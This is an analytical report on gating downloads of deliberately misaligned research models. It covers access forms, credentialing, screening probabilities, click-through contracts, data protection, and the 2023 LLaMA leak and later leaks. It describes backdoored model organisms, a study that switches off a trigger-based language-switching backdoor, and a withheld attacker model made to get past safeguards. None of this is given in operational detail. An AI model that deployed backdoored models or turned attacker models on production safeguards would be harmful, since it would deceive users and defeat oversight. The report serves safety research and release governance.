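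Some authors ask for a training certificate. *My-Gated-Model*, an empty repository that demonstrates Hugging Face's gate settings, requires one from CITI, which provides research ethics courses. The form has a field for a link where the author can verify the certificate. Stanford's Shah Lab, which hosts gated medical models, also asks for ethics training, according to its post on Hugging Face's forum.

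The course covers research on human data or specimens, so it would teach a user little about handling a misaligned model. Completing it mostly shows that the person was willing to make some effort. A valid certificate can also name MIT when its holder has no connection to MIT, because PhysioNet's *What is credentialing?* tells applicants from every university to register for the course as "Massachusetts Institute of Technology Affiliates". Registering this way makes the course free and lets staff check the training record directly with CITI.

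### Approval through the author's own website

People who applied for Llama 2 on Meta's website first had to accept the licence and acceptable use policy. Meta then emailed approved users a download link that expired after 24 hours or a certain number of downloads.

To get *Llama 2* through Hugging Face, people had to fill out a second form and tick a box confirming that Meta had already approved their download on its website. The email addresses on the two sites had to match. Meta's *Access Llama 2 on Hugging Face* gave a processing time of one to two days. Meta's *Kaggle* page describes the same email check for Kaggle, another site that hosts models.

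The matching addresses showed that the same person probably controlled both accounts, but didn't identify that person. Because the link expired, it was harder to pass on, but this didn't make the downloaded file any harder to pass on.

Meta's *Request Access to Llama Models* form asks for a legal name, a date of birth and the full name of the applicant's organisation, without acronyms. Mistakes may prevent access. Meta doesn't explain these instructions, but they would make sense if a program checks the names against a list, such as a list of sanctioned organisations. A small research group would gain little from building a similar website unless it had better evidence of who applicants are than Hugging Face's form provides, such as an existing list of people who work on backdoor detection.

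### Credentialed access at PhysioNet

PhysioNet, a repository of medical research data run by a laboratory at MIT, combines several of these checks. Most of its data is open, but sensitive datasets require approval. One of them is MIMIC, a large collection of hospital records. According to MIMIC's access guide and PhysioNet's own instructions, an applicant goes through these steps:

1. The applicant creates an account, takes the CITI course and submits the full completion report.
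2. They describe themselves and their research, and give their affiliation. Students and postdocs must name their supervisor as a reference, and nobody may name themselves or a fellow student.
3. They can add an institutional email address or link an ORCID record to help staff verify the affiliation.
4. A PhysioNet employee reviews the application. If staff write to the reference, the application waits for a reply. Approval usually takes one to two weeks.
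5. The applicant signs a separate agreement for each dataset and can then download it.

Access is individual, as it is on Hugging Face, and PhysioNet forbids users to share the data even within a team or a class.

An impostor would have a much harder time getting through PhysioNet's application process than an ordinary form. Someone posing as a student would need a supervisor who answers email from a believable address. But reviewing applications takes a lot of work. ORCID reports that staff were reviewing about 350 a week in 2022, and in April of that year PhysioNet (2022) warned applicants to expect delays of up to 45 days.

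Linking an ORCID record makes the review faster, but only about 190 users a month did so in the year to February 2022. If they were all applicants, and if the rate of 350 applications a week held throughout, roughly one applicant in eight linked a record. Staff probably had to check most of the others in slower ways.

PhysioNet's software is open source, and the University of Toronto has used it for a project on AI in medicine. A research group could also use it, but following the steps by hand would be easier for a model organism that attracts twenty requests.

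The comparison with medical data has a limit. Many privacy breaches come from carelessness, which a course and a named supervisor should help prevent. They should also help prevent accidental deployment of a misaligned model. They are less useful against someone who wants to misuse the model and is willing to complete the course first.

### How much does screening help?

Suppose a research group gates a backdoored model and receives 200 requests, 198 from people who want to study the model and two from people who want to misuse it. A reviewer accepts 85% of the honest requesters and 50% of those acting in bad faith. These numbers are invented, but such a reviewer would be doing considerably better than chance.

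The reviewer refuses about 30 of the 198 honest requesters (15%). The chance of refusing both bad-faith requesters is 0.5 × 0.5, or 25%, so the chance that at least one of them gets the model is 75%. In general, with *k* bad-faith requesters, each accepted with probability *q*, the chance that at least one gets the model is 1 − (1 − *q*)<sup>*k*</sup>.

| Situation | Honest people refused | Chance that at least one bad-faith requester gets in |
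|---|---|---|
| Automatic approval | 0 | 100% |
| The reviewer described above | About 30 | 75% |
| The same reviewer, but anyone refused in bad faith tries once more from a new account | About 30 | 94% |
| A stricter reviewer who accepts 70% of honest and 20% of bad-faith requesters | About 59 | 36% |

To bring the chance down to 10%, the reviewer would have to refuse about 95% of bad-faith requesters, which is hard to do by reading a web form.

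The calculation assumes that the reviewer judges the two bad-faith requests independently. If both requests use the same story, the reviewer may well accept or refuse them together, and the chance that at least one is accepted could fall to 50%. Except in the third row, the calculation also assumes that everyone applies only once, although a rejected user could open another account. It leaves out honest requesters who later pass the model on or have it stolen, so the real risk is higher.

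The 75% figure matters most if a bad-faith requester would publish the file, because one success is then enough to defeat the gate. If bad-faith requesters would only use the file themselves, the expected number of misusers matters more. The reviewer cuts that number from two to one, but also denies access to about 30 honest people.

Screening works better for a model that few people want. If one requester in a hundred acts in bad faith and the model gets only 20 requests, the same reviewer has about a 10% chance of letting in at least one bad-faith requester. The author also has time to investigate each request properly, since 20 requests at 15 minutes each take five hours, while 200 would take 50.

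An author can rarely measure these acceptance rates, because people who misuse a model seldom report it. Honest people who are refused are much easier to find because they complain.

### Refusals and delays

*When Models Meet Users* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) is a study of 662 discussion threads about 38 popular models on Hugging Face. Two annotators labelled each thread with one or more topics. Access permission was the most frequent topic in the access and licensing category, with 85 cases. Among the 331 threads about general language models, it was the most frequent topic overall, with 69 cases.

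Users complained mainly about unexplained refusals and unpredictable waits. One suspected the author had rejected them because of their name or because they had described themselves as an "independent researcher". Another was used to getting access within two hours but had been waiting three days for a Llama 4 model.

Most of these threads concerned Meta's Llama models, which made up seven of the 21 general language models in the study. The sample also left out models with fewer than 50 discussion threads, which would exclude nearly every model organism. So the study shows that gates on popular models cause a lot of frustration, but not what share of requests authors refuse.

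The discussion pages for SAM 3 and SAM 3.1 give a more detailed picture of who gets refused:

- landrock0720, in *Request for Manual Review / Reset of Rejected SAM 3 Access*, is an independent researcher who wanted to label images of industrial materials.
- hallowheart, in *Request for reconsideration of gated model access*, gives an affiliation with the Harbin Institute of Technology and wanted to study how robots handle objects.
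- Cymbidiumssp, in *Request to reset rejected SAM 3 access application*, gives an affiliation with Wuhan University and planned to find waste dumps in aerial and satellite images.
- stone0218, in *reset of SAM 3.1 access request*, works for a media company in Chongqing and wanted to track characters and props in short drama videos.

Several of these users are in China or name a Chinese institution, and two have a university affiliation. Meta may be applying trade controls, which stone0218 promises to respect, but the refused users don't know why they were refused.

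We can't estimate a refusal rate from these posts. SAM 3.1 had 79,176 downloads in a month, according to Meta's model page, and people who get access have no reason to post about it. Some refusals may also be due to incomplete forms. In *Request to reset rejected SAM 3.1 access application*, zrcml123 says they had not knowingly completed the form and thought missing details might be the cause.

Even so, a form is a poor way to tell honest applicants from dishonest ones. All of the users in these posts describe peaceful projects, and several promise not to share the weights, but a dishonest applicant could write the same things. Refusing an applicant may not keep the weights from them either, since Æmotion Studio's copy of *SAM 3.1* is available on Hugging Face without a gate.

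As with Llama 3.3, applicants for Llama 2 could get different answers on Meta's website and on Hugging Face. In *Approved by Llama, denied by HF for Llama2-HF*, Meta had already given download links to an engineer working alone when it rejected their request on Hugging Face, so they could still get the model.

Gating may harm misalignment research most by discouraging people from starting work at all. For *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models*, Bucknall and Trager (2023) interviewed AI researchers and reviewed published safety studies, and found that some researchers had dropped whole lines of work because they couldn't get enough access to suitable models. Those were mostly commercial models with private weights, which restrict researchers more than a slow approval process does. But a student with a three-month project could easily give up on a model organism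 if approval takes 45 days, and the model's author would never hear about it.

### The case for verified access

Supporters of verified access argue that good checks let developers share things they would otherwise withhold. In *Beyond the Binary*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) propose several levels of access between open and closed, so that developers can share capable models under suitable conditions, with openness tied to evidence that a model's risks can be controlled. A deliberately misaligned model could hardly meet a standard based on its good behaviour, so its author has to rely more on choosing who can use it.

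OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber programme gives vetted users more freedom to use its models for computer security. In April 2026 the company planned to admit thousands of individuals and hundreds of security teams, according to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026). The programme had started in February with automated identity checks. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models* describes additional levels for people who can also show they work in cyber defence. This division is sensible because an identity document shows only who someone is.

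Biologists have made similar proposals for AI tools that could help someone design a dangerous pathogen. In *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026), NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, recommends matching the checks to each tool's risk. CEPI, which funds vaccine development, plans to do this on its pandemic preparedness platform.

*Know Your Scientist* (2026) borrows from banking, where "know your customer" rules require banks to establish who their clients are. It proposes three layers of protection for biological AI:

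- research institutions vouch for their own members and take responsibility for vetting them
- software screens what the tool produces
- the provider watches for patterns of use that don't fit the user's stated research.

The paper argues that checking identity without monitoring misses people whose misuse develops gradually. This is a serious problem for gated weights because the author can't monitor a downloaded copy. Of the three layers, only the institution's promise is left. OpenAI hosts its models and can continue to monitor verified users, so its programme's success would be weak evidence that the same identity checks are enough for downloadable weights.

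### Do the checks favour insiders?

Most of the stronger checks are easy to pass for someone at a well-known university, who already has an institutional address, a supervisor and perhaps some papers. They are hard for an independent researcher, who may have none of these and still be better at finding backdoors. Bucknall and Trager recommend deeper access for "sufficiently trusted researchers, working on sufficiently relevant projects". If the author of a model organism decides what is sufficient, they may also be choosing who gets to criticise their work.

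Affiliation arguably deserves some weight, because a university can investigate and discipline a member who breaks a promise, while nobody has that power over an independent researcher. But this only helps if the university knows about the request. Using an institutional email address doesn't by itself notify the university, and a student can get the model without their supervisor knowing.

NTI proposes to address the fairness problem by using transparent criteria and applying them consistently. Published criteria would have helped the people refused access to SAM 3.1, who had to guess what was wrong, but they would also help a dishonest applicant prepare a better story. That drawback is fairly small if the criteria require evidence that is hard to fake, such as a reply from a known researcher, and larger if they require only a convincing paragraph.

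MIMIC's rules describe an institutional email address as "not required, but helpful", which leaves some room for people without the usual credentials. An author of a model organism can also accept evidence of the applicant's work. An outsider could show a public repository with a working backdoor detector, put their Hugging Face username in it, and explain in a short call how they would test the model. This takes more of the author's time than checking an email address, but it probably reveals more about the person's purpose. It would also identify some insiders who have excellent credentials but no particular use for the model.

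## What does clicking "I agree" commit a user to?

Because an author can't check what a requester intends, many gates also require a promise. Anyone who clicks "Agree and send request" on the form for the insecure code model promises not to deploy it or share the weights. That click probably creates a binding contract, but it is much less clear what the author could do if the user broke it. People who get the file some other way haven't made this promise.

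### How a click becomes a contract

A contract needs an offer and an acceptance, and in English and American law each side must also give something. When a model is gated, the author offers access on certain terms, and the user accepts by clicking and gives a promise in return for the files. US courts mainly ask whether the user had reasonable notice of the terms and did something that clearly showed agreement. To prove this later, the author needs a record of who agreed to which terms and when.

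*Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) cites two cases in which companies failed to hold users to their terms. In *Specht v. Netscape* (2002), people downloaded a free program by clicking a button, and they would have seen the licence terms only if they had scrolled down the page. In *Nguyen v. Barnes & Noble* (2014), a bookseller linked to its terms at the bottom of every page, but customers never had to open the link or tick a box. Both companies wanted to send the dispute to arbitration under their terms, and both courts found that the users had not agreed to them.

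Lawyers call terms "browsewrap" if a website only links to them, and "clickwrap" if the user must actively accept them. Chae and colleagues describe *Specht* as a clickwrap case, which is misleading because nothing on the visible part of the page connected the download button to the terms.

| Where the terms are | What the user does | Is there probably a contract? |
|---|---|---|
| In a policy that the download page doesn't mention | Downloads the file | No |
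| Behind a link at the bottom of the page | Downloads the file | Usually not |
| Below the download button, out of sight | Clicks "Download" | Usually not |
| On the request form, next to a button marked "Agree" | Clicks the button | Usually yes |

A Hugging Face gate can easily meet the conditions in the last row, but only if the model's author writes some terms. Otherwise, the user agrees only to share their contact details. Some large developers don't show users their terms. Alibaba has a usage policy for its Qwen models but doesn't mention it on the model cards. Qwen models made up 19.2% of the 500 most downloaded models that Chae and colleagues examined in January 2026.

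*DACE*, which withheld its attacker model, requires people who want the full collection of attack prompts to accept a non-misuse agreement. For the attacker itself, Yu and colleagues' paper states only that no unauthorised third party may use it against production systems without written permission. Someone who rebuilt the attacker from the published recipe would not have agreed to that condition.

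### Who has actually agreed?

Hugging Face's access report gives the account and the time of each request. It doesn't need to include the terms, because the author can look up that day's wording in the model card's version history. But if the user invented their name and affiliation, the author has a contract without knowing whom to hold to it.

The gate's approval setting makes little difference to the contract, because the author can ask users for the same promises under automatic or manual approval. With manual approval, the user clicks "I agree" before the author decides whether to grant access. If the author refuses, the user has received nothing in return for those promises and is probably not bound by the terms.

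Some people may have access without having clicked "I agree" to the current terms: collaborators whom the author added directly, members of the organisation that owns the model, users approved for a collection before the model joined it, and users approved before the author changed the terms. For a dangerous model, it would be sensible to send these people the terms separately and ask for a reply.

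### Two gates and their terms

Apertus 1.5 is a pair of ordinary open language models from Swiss public research institutions, meant for wide use. *Apertus v1.5 Technical Report* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) describes a gate that records each user's agreement to an acceptable use policy.

However, the team also releases the weights under Apache 2.0. That licence grants broad rights to use, change and redistribute the files, doesn't require anyone to accept it, and lists all the conditions for redistribution. Chae and colleagues argue that this leaves no room for limits on use, and that the licence often overrides a policy published alongside it.

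Clicking "I agree" gives the Apertus team a somewhat better argument, because the user has made a separate promise. But the user can reply that the licence permits what the policy forbids. They can also pass the model on under Apache 2.0 to someone who has never seen the policy. Xu and colleagues explicitly do not claim that their arrangements are legally sufficient. An author who wants a promise not to share a misaligned model to have any force should not publish the model under a licence that allows sharing.

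The second example is closer to the models this report covers. In *LLM Forensics* (Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues, 2026), a French team studied language models with a harmless backdoor that makes them continue an English text in French or German after a trigger of three Latin-sounding words. The team trained sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into separate features, and found some features that controlled the switch in language. In one run, turning off the selected features reduced the share of triggered texts that continued in French from 82% to 3%.

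Users of these tools must accept a licence that forbids using them, "or insights derived from them", to train or deploy models with harmful hidden behaviours. The part about insights is very hard to enforce. The main insights are in the paper, which people can read without accepting the licence. Even if a user of the tools later released a harmful backdoored model, Antoun and colleagues would have to show that the idea came from the tools.

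Read literally, the licence also forbids a safety researcher from using the tools to train a new model organism with a harmful backdoor, a routine practice in this field. Careful researchers are the most likely to notice this and change their plans. A better term would forbid deployment but allow training for controlled experiments.

### People who never clicked

An approved user who uploads the insecure code model to another site breaks a promise that a stranger who downloads the copy never made. A colleague who finds the file on a laboratory's shared drive hasn't made it either. Henderson and Lemley (2024), in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*, argue that terms of service can bind at most the people who deal with the AI company. Their example is a competitor who collects a model's answers after a user has posted them online, but the reasoning applies equally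 to copied weights.

The author can require approved users to include the terms with any copy they share. This doesn't help much, because a user who is already breaking the ban on sharing is unlikely to include them.

Copyright could fill this gap if it protects weights, which is unsettled. It doesn't depend on agreement, so a stranger who copied protected weights without permission would infringe it even if they had never heard of the gate. Henderson and Lemley think copyright probably doesn't protect weights. It protects human expression, whereas a training algorithm produces the weights, and courts could see the numbers as purely functional, like the settings of a machine. Chae and colleagues also consider protection unlikely but note that there is no settled precedent.

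A model organism's creator could argue that they made many creative choices, such as writing the documents that taught the model its hidden objective. Copyright might protect those documents, but not necessarily the weights produced by training on them. Most model organisms also start from another developer's model, so even if copyright did protect weights, the creator's claim would cover only the changes.

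The lack of copyright may even weaken the contract with the person who clicked. According to Henderson and Lemley, some US courts will not enforce a contract term that forbids copying something copyright law leaves free to copy, because federal copyright law can override claims based on state contract law, a doctrine called preemption. In those courts, the promise not to share the weights would be more vulnerable than the promise not to deploy them, because a ban on sharing resembles a copyright. That would leave an author who mainly fears a leak with the weaker of the two protections. Henderson and Lemley do expect terms about responsible use to hold up better than terms that stop users from competing with the developer, and gates on misaligned models mostly contain terms about responsible use.

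### Has anyone enforced such terms?

As of December 2024, Henderson and Lemley had found no model developer that had gone to court for money or an injunction over its terms of use. The only enforcement they found was the suspension of some accounts, though this may have changed since. No developer had sued the many users of open image generators who made sexual images of people without their consent, although almost all of these generators' licences forbid it. Meta sent takedown notices after LLaMA leaked, but these are copyright complaints to websites and don't depend on anyone having agreed to the terms.

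Özcan and colleagues give another example of terms having little effect. People allegedly used Meta's open models for Chinese military purposes, although the licence explicitly forbids this. If the terms of a company that can afford lawyers don't stop such use, a university group's terms are unlikely to.

An academic author who wanted to sue would face a series of obstacles:

1. They have to learn about the breach. Chae and colleagues point out that developers of open models often have no practical way to monitor what users do with them, and a company that quietly deploys a model organism has no reason to announce it.
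2. They have to connect the breach to a person, and the access report can't show which approved user passed on a copy.
3. They need someone who can sue. A research group is usually not a legal person, so the terms should name the university or company to which the user makes the promise.
4. They have to pay for the case, and if the user lives abroad, they may need a foreign court to enforce the judgment.
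5. They have to ask for something worth having. Damages normally compensate for financial loss, and a group that gave the model away for free has lost little money. A court can order the user to delete the files, but this doesn't affect anyone else's copies.

Henderson and Lemley don't think legal costs are a serious obstacle for the largest AI companies, and they think lawyers might take the worst cases for free. I expect few lawyers would volunteer for a case about a chat model that recommends chocolate, but more might if a leaked model had helped someone cause serious harm.

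Public authorities can sometimes act where a model's author can't. In August 2024 the San Francisco City Attorney sued the operators of websites that used modified open models to make sexual images of people without their consent. The suit relied on state business law, so it didn't matter whether the operators had agreed to any terms. Henderson and Lemley generally prefer this approach. They want legislation to separate good uses of AI from bad ones, partly because private terms can discourage honest research.

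### What the click is still good for

The "I agree" page is probably most useful as a warning. Many people accept terms without reading them, so the author should describe the planted behaviour in the heading and in a checkbox, and put the legal detail further down. This should prevent some accidental deployments without legal action.

A recorded click also makes it hard for a user to claim that they didn't know the terms, which can matter outside court. If a student deploys the insecure code model on a public website, the author can send the student's supervisor the exact terms and the date the student accepted them. The university can then act under its own rules, which is much cheaper than a lawsuit. This approach works only for users who gave their real name and have an employer or university that cares.

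Finally, the gate gives the author a list of people to contact if something turns out to be wrong with the model. The Apertus team uses its gate to reach deployers with updates. Deployers would need to know about problems like the one when Apertus 1.5 came out, when the software that runs it mishandled requests to outside tools if the model's thinking mode was on. Researchers who release a model organism might want to report that the trigger goes off more often than they thought, or that training damaged the model in a way that affects published results. The Pando models had the second problem, and since they were public, there may be no list of the people who had already downloaded them.

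A recall of this kind is only a request, which users can ignore. Their addresses also go out of date, and people who got the model from a mirror aren't on the list. The recall should still reach most of the honest users of a small model organism, who are the most likely to act on it.

### The author's duties over the data

The list contains personal data, and the author is responsible for the copy they hold. The main law in Europe is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which can also apply to authors elsewhere who offer a model to people in the European Union. For a university group, the university is usually the responsible body. In outline, it has to:

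- have a lawful reason for collecting the data, and collect no more than it needs
- tell users what the data is for and how long it will keep it
- let users see their data, and delete it on request unless there is a good reason to keep it
- keep the data secure, and normally report a serious breach to the regulator within 72 hours.

The Apertus team has a privacy policy and an acceptable use policy. A small group could cover most of the privacy policy in a few sentences on the request form. Those sentences should mention recalls, because a user who shared an email address to get a model hasn't necessarily agreed to receive messages about it years later.

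These duties partly conflict with the reasons for having a gate. A recall list is useful for as long as people have copies, which may be indefinitely, but the GDPR requires the author to delete data that is no longer needed. The GDPR does allow authors to keep data they need for legal claims, so they don't have to erase their only evidence of a user's promise on request. But the longer they keep the list, the more time someone has to steal it, and a thief could learn from it whose computers hold a copy of a dangerous model.

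## What did the 2023 leak of LLaMA show?

The best-known leak of restricted weights involved LLaMA, a family of language models that Meta released in February 2023 to approved researchers only. About a week later, somebody posted the files where anyone could download them.

### From the announcement to the torrent

*How Mark Zuckerberg has fully rebuilt Meta around Llama* (Goldman, 2024) reports that Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, blamed the hostile reaction to Galactica when asked why LLaMA wasn't open to everyone. Meta had openly released Galactica, a language model trained on scientific texts, in November 2022, along with a public demo. The demo cited papers that didn't exist and described the benefits of eating crushed glass, and Meta shut it down after three days.

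Meta said officially in *Introducing LLaMA* (24 February 2023) that it was restricting access to "maintain integrity and prevent misuse". It offered the model in four sizes, from 7 to 65 billion parameters, under a licence for non-commercial research. Academics, people at government and civil society organisations, and industry laboratories could apply for access, and Meta would decide case by case.

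Meta distributed LLaMA's weights through its own application process, not through a gate on a model hub. The instructions in Meta's *LLaMA* code repository sent applicants to a Google form. Meta then emailed approved applicants a signed link, a web address containing a code that its servers accepted as proof of permission. The applicant pasted the link into a short script, which downloaded the weights. Anyone with the link could download them this way.

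On Friday 3 March, a user of the anonymous forum 4chan posted a torrent of the models. A torrent lets people download a large file from each other's computers, so it keeps working as long as some of them continue to share it. Somebody also proposed adding the torrent link to the download instructions in Meta's own code repository. Analytics India Magazine's *Meta’s LLaMA Leaked to the Public, Thanks To 4chan* describes this as mocking the application process.

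The leaked files were genuine. Matthew Di Ferrante, an engineer who could compare them with the official version, told The Verge that they matched (*Meta’s powerful AI language model has leaked online*).

Shawn Presser, an independent researcher, helped the files spread much faster. In a 6 March interview transcript posted under his username (shawwn, 2023), he explains that he started downloading the torrent, saw that it would take more than 16 hours, and looked through the files that had already arrived. One contained the signed link that Meta had sent to the leaker, who had apparently included it by accident. The link still worked, so Presser downloaded LLaMA directly from Meta's servers without approval, at 220 megabytes a second, and told everyone how to do the same.

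Meta disabled the link within two hours. Presser then spent another 90 minutes copying the weights to a storage service that doesn't charge for downloads, and changed his download script to use the new address. He assumed that thousands of people got the model this way.

### How Meta and Congress responded

Meta didn't deny the leak. In a statement that Vice's *Facebook’s Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online* prints in full, it acknowledged that "some have tried to circumvent the approval process" but defended the release strategy. It also began sending takedown requests. Clément Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, shared one and warned users not to upload the weights.

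On 20 March a contractor acting for Meta sent the code-hosting site GitHub a copyright complaint about Presser's repository. Meta's *Notice of Claimed Infringement via Email* (2023) claimed that most of the copies other users had made of the repository also infringed, so GitHub applied the complaint to the whole network of 403 repositories. GitHub acted without waiting for a court to decide whether copyright protects weights. The repositories held a script for downloading LLaMA, so removing them did not affect the torrent or the copies people already had.

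In June, Hawley and Blumenthal (2023), the senior Republican and the chair of a Senate subcommittee on privacy and technology, wrote to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, about the leak. They put "leak" in quotation marks because they thought Meta should have expected the model to spread. Among other things, they asked how many researchers Meta had approved, how it had chosen them, and whether it had considered offering LLaMA through an API or on Meta's own machines instead.

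Zuckerberg declined to comment to VentureBeat on the letter. VentureBeat also quoted experts who saw the letter as a threat to open-source AI. The number of approved researchers doesn't seem to be public, although it would be useful to anyone trying to learn from the leak.

### What people feared, and what followed

The main fear was fraud. Jeffrey Ladish, a security researcher, told people to expect "loads of personalized spam and phishing attempts". Presser, who was much more optimistic, described a system that could phone elderly people all day and trick them into giving up their bank details. He thought this unlikely because most criminals lacked the skill and patience to build one.

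Hawley and Blumenthal pointed out that LLaMA had few safeguards. When asked to write a note posing as somebody's son in need of money, ChatGPT refused and LLaMA complied. The leaked model resembled an abliterated one in this respect, but it had no refusals to remove because Meta had not trained it to refuse.

Others doubted that much would happen. The Verge quoted two researchers, Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, who said people had been predicting a wave of malicious use for some time without any documented cases. Stella Biderman, who directed the research group EleutherAI, expected hardware to be the main limit, since most people couldn't run the largest version.

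The limits on use weakened quickly. Many early users found LLaMA's output poor. Presser traced this to the default settings in Meta's code, which among other problems let the model repeat itself endlessly, and he fixed them within days. On 10 March the programmer Georgi Gerganov released llama.cpp, free software that made it practical to run the smaller versions on ordinary computers. Presser had expected someone to turn LLaMA into something like ChatGPT within two years at most. Stanford researchers released Alpaca, a chatbot based on the smallest LLaMA, before the end of March.

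Alpaca is weak evidence about the leak, because university researchers could apply to Meta for the weights. It does show how quickly capable people can build derivatives of a base model once they have it, with or without permission.

The documented harm from these early months is modest. By June, the uses of LLaMA that Hawley and Blumenthal could cite were the Alpaca demo, which Stanford had taken offline after it gave false and troubling answers, and automated conversations on the dating app Tinder. In November 2024 Reuters reported that China's army had built applications on an early version of Llama, but Meta had released Llama 2 publicly by then, so the report doesn't show that the army needed the leak.

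This record probably understates misuse, since a fraudulent email doesn't show which model wrote it. But Ladish predicted large volumes of spam and phishing, and if LLaMA had caused a great increase, someone would have had a good chance of noticing. The senators were looking for examples and had good reason to include a serious one.

After the leak, Meta decided to release its next model more openly, nearly the opposite of what the senators wanted. Executives told Goldman that demand for the leaked model had surprised them and that outsiders had urged them to open the next version. They discussed it in weekly calls. On 18 July 2023 Meta released Llama 2 for research and commercial use, though companies with more than 700 million monthly users needed separate permission. People still had to apply for access, but it was no longer limited to researchers.

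The leak was one of several causes. LeCun had favoured open releases since he joined the company in 2013, and Meta was trying to catch up with OpenAI. The executives were also speaking in 2024, after Llama had become a success, and hindsight may have made the leak seem more useful as market research than it was.

### What failed?

We can't tell whether better vetting would have stopped the leak, because nobody has publicly identified the person behind it and the people who described Meta's vetting hadn't seen its records. *Hawley and Blumenthal Demand Answers from Meta, Warn of Misuse After ‘Leak’* (2023), a press release from Senator Josh Hawley's office, described Meta's vetting and safeguards as apparently minimal. The Decoder reported numerous Reddit comments saying that Meta had granted access without asking many questions, but Presser had the impression that Meta picked its researchers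 by hand.

A careful reviewer might well have approved this person. Someone who believes AI models should be free to all can have a real university post, a good publication record and a sensible research plan. They would pass the checks described earlier because those checks are designed to catch impostors and people with harmful plans. Or the approved researcher may only have forwarded the link to a colleague, who then posted the files.

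A Hugging Face gate would have partly avoided the weakness of the signed link. Presser would have needed the access token of an approved account, and the model's author could have blocked that account. Blocking it would have closed the fast route from Meta's servers but not affected the torrent, which already contained the weights.

The link also gave Meta a way to trace the leak. Presser thought that Meta had generated a separate link for each person and could search its list for the one in the torrent. That would be better evidence than Hugging Face's access report, which only lists everyone who had permission. But Meta had this evidence only because the leaker carelessly left the link among the files, and it could only help Meta punish someone afterwards. Meta apparently never sued, judging by Henderson and Lemley's search for such cases.

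Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, later said that the attempt to restrict LLaMA "felt a bit like Swiss cheese". Meta closed one of the gaps within two hours. That is fast for any organisation and would be very fast for a university group, but it made little difference because copies were already on other people's machines. Meta could not have recalled them even with perfect tracing and quick takedowns.

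This leaves the number of holders, which the author of a gated model can control.

### How the risk grows with the number of holders

Suppose *n* people hold the weights and each leaks them with probability *p*. If they act independently, the chance that nobody leaks them is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>, so the chance of at least one leak is 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>.

The values of *p* in this table are invented, since nobody has measured how often approved users leak models.

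| Holders | *p* = 0.05% | *p* = 0.5% | *p* = 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1% | 10% | 64% |
| 50 | 2% | 22% | 92% |
| 1,000 | 39% | Over 99% | Almost 100% |

In the middle column, only one in 200 holders would leak the model, yet a leak is still almost certain with 1,000 of them. To keep the risk below 10% with that many holders, an author would need people so reliable that only about one in 10,000 would ever leak the file, and the author can't establish that about a stranger from a form or a reference.

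The earlier example of 200 requests for a backdoored model left out leaks by honest requesters. The reviewer accepted about 168 honest people and had a 75% chance of accepting at least one of the two acting in bad faith. If each honest person has a 0.5% chance of passing on a copy, the chance that at least one of them does is 57%. If anyone accepted in bad faith is certain to leak the model, the chance of at least one leak rises to 89%.

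Independence is a strong assumption, because holders read the same forums and may all be more tempted to leak a model when many people are asking for it. Suppose *p* is equally likely to be 1% for every holder, because the model is in demand, or zero for every holder, because nobody cares about it. The average is still 0.5%, but the risk with 1,000 holders drops from over 99% to about 50%. With 50 holders, it falls only from 22% to about 20%. The risk for a model with many holders therefore depends heavily on whether anyone wants a copy.

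The formula also ignores time. An approved user may keep the file for years, change jobs, or lose a laptop, so *p* should cover the whole time they have it. LLaMA's leak after one week could have happened with many holders who were each quite trustworthy or with fewer who were less so. The leak can't be used to estimate *p* without the number that the senators asked for.

### Later leaks of restricted weights

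In mid-2023 Stability AI offered researchers SDXL 0.9, an early version of an image generator, this time with a gate on Hugging Face. The company asked applicants to log in with an academic email address and limited the licence to non-commercial research. Some testers and other creators also had early access.

The SDXL 0.9 weights leaked despite the gate. Civitai (2023), a site where people share image models, noted in its log of the release that they were on torrent sites. It later crossed this passage out, apparently because Stability had opened the downloads to everyone. By 11 July, Stability had restored the gate but was accepting all applications. Civitai didn't identify the source of the torrent, which might have been an approved researcher, one of the testers, or somebody who got the files from them.

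Stability lost little from the leak because it planned to release the finished version openly in mid-July. The leak mostly gave people an unfinished model a few weeks early. Removing access restrictions after a leak would be a much bigger change for a misaligned model with no planned open release.

In the other case, a language model called "miqu" appeared on Hugging Face from an unknown account in January 2024. Arthur Mensch, chief executive of the French company Mistral, confirmed on X that an employee of an early-access customer had leaked a compressed version of one of Mistral's older models. Mistral had watermarked the copy, which may have helped it find the source.

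Mistral knew its customer and could end the relationship, which gave it more power than most authors have over a stranger. But trusting the company also meant trusting its employees. If an author approves 50 organisations and 20 people in each can open the file, the formula should use 1,000 holders. Even if the author approves individual accounts instead, unapproved colleagues may still be able to open the file if they share a drive with someone who was approved.

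### Would a misaligned research model leak in the same way?

People wanted LLaMA because it was useful. Meta reported that even the 13-billion-parameter version beat OpenAI's much larger GPT-3 on many tests, and people could run LLaMA on their own hardware without paying OpenAI. Whoever leaked it could therefore expect an enthusiastic audience. Presser's announcement of his copy received more than 140,000 views, and he thought the leak was good for the world.

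A model organism that adds chocolate to recipes offers a leaker almost none of this. Few people would download the torrent, and it would stop working once nobody shared it. Researchers who want the model can usually get it by asking. Each holder is therefore probably much less likely to leak it than each LLaMA holder was to leak LLaMA, and there are fewer holders. With 20 holders and a *p* of 0.05%, the risk of a leak is about 1%.

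Low demand for a model does less to prevent careless leaks. A researcher who has forgotten the terms may upload a fine-tuned version to an open repository, whether or not anyone wants it. This could even be more likely with a model that seems harmless.

Demand also varies among misaligned models. Many people want chatbots that don't refuse requests, so demand for an abliterated model is closer to demand for LLaMA than for the chocolate model. The attacker model from *DACE* could attract both criminals and people who enjoy getting past safeguards. If its developers gated it, some people with access would probably face pressure to share it. A frightening description on the model card could make it more attractive.

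Demand for a backdoored model is a poor measure of its danger. The harm from the LLaMA leak depended largely on how many people used the model and for what. An attacker who wants to plant a backdoored model in one company needs only one copy and has good reason to keep it secret, so nobody else might ever learn of the leak. The lack of known leaks of model organisms is therefore less reassuring than it would be for a popular chatbot.

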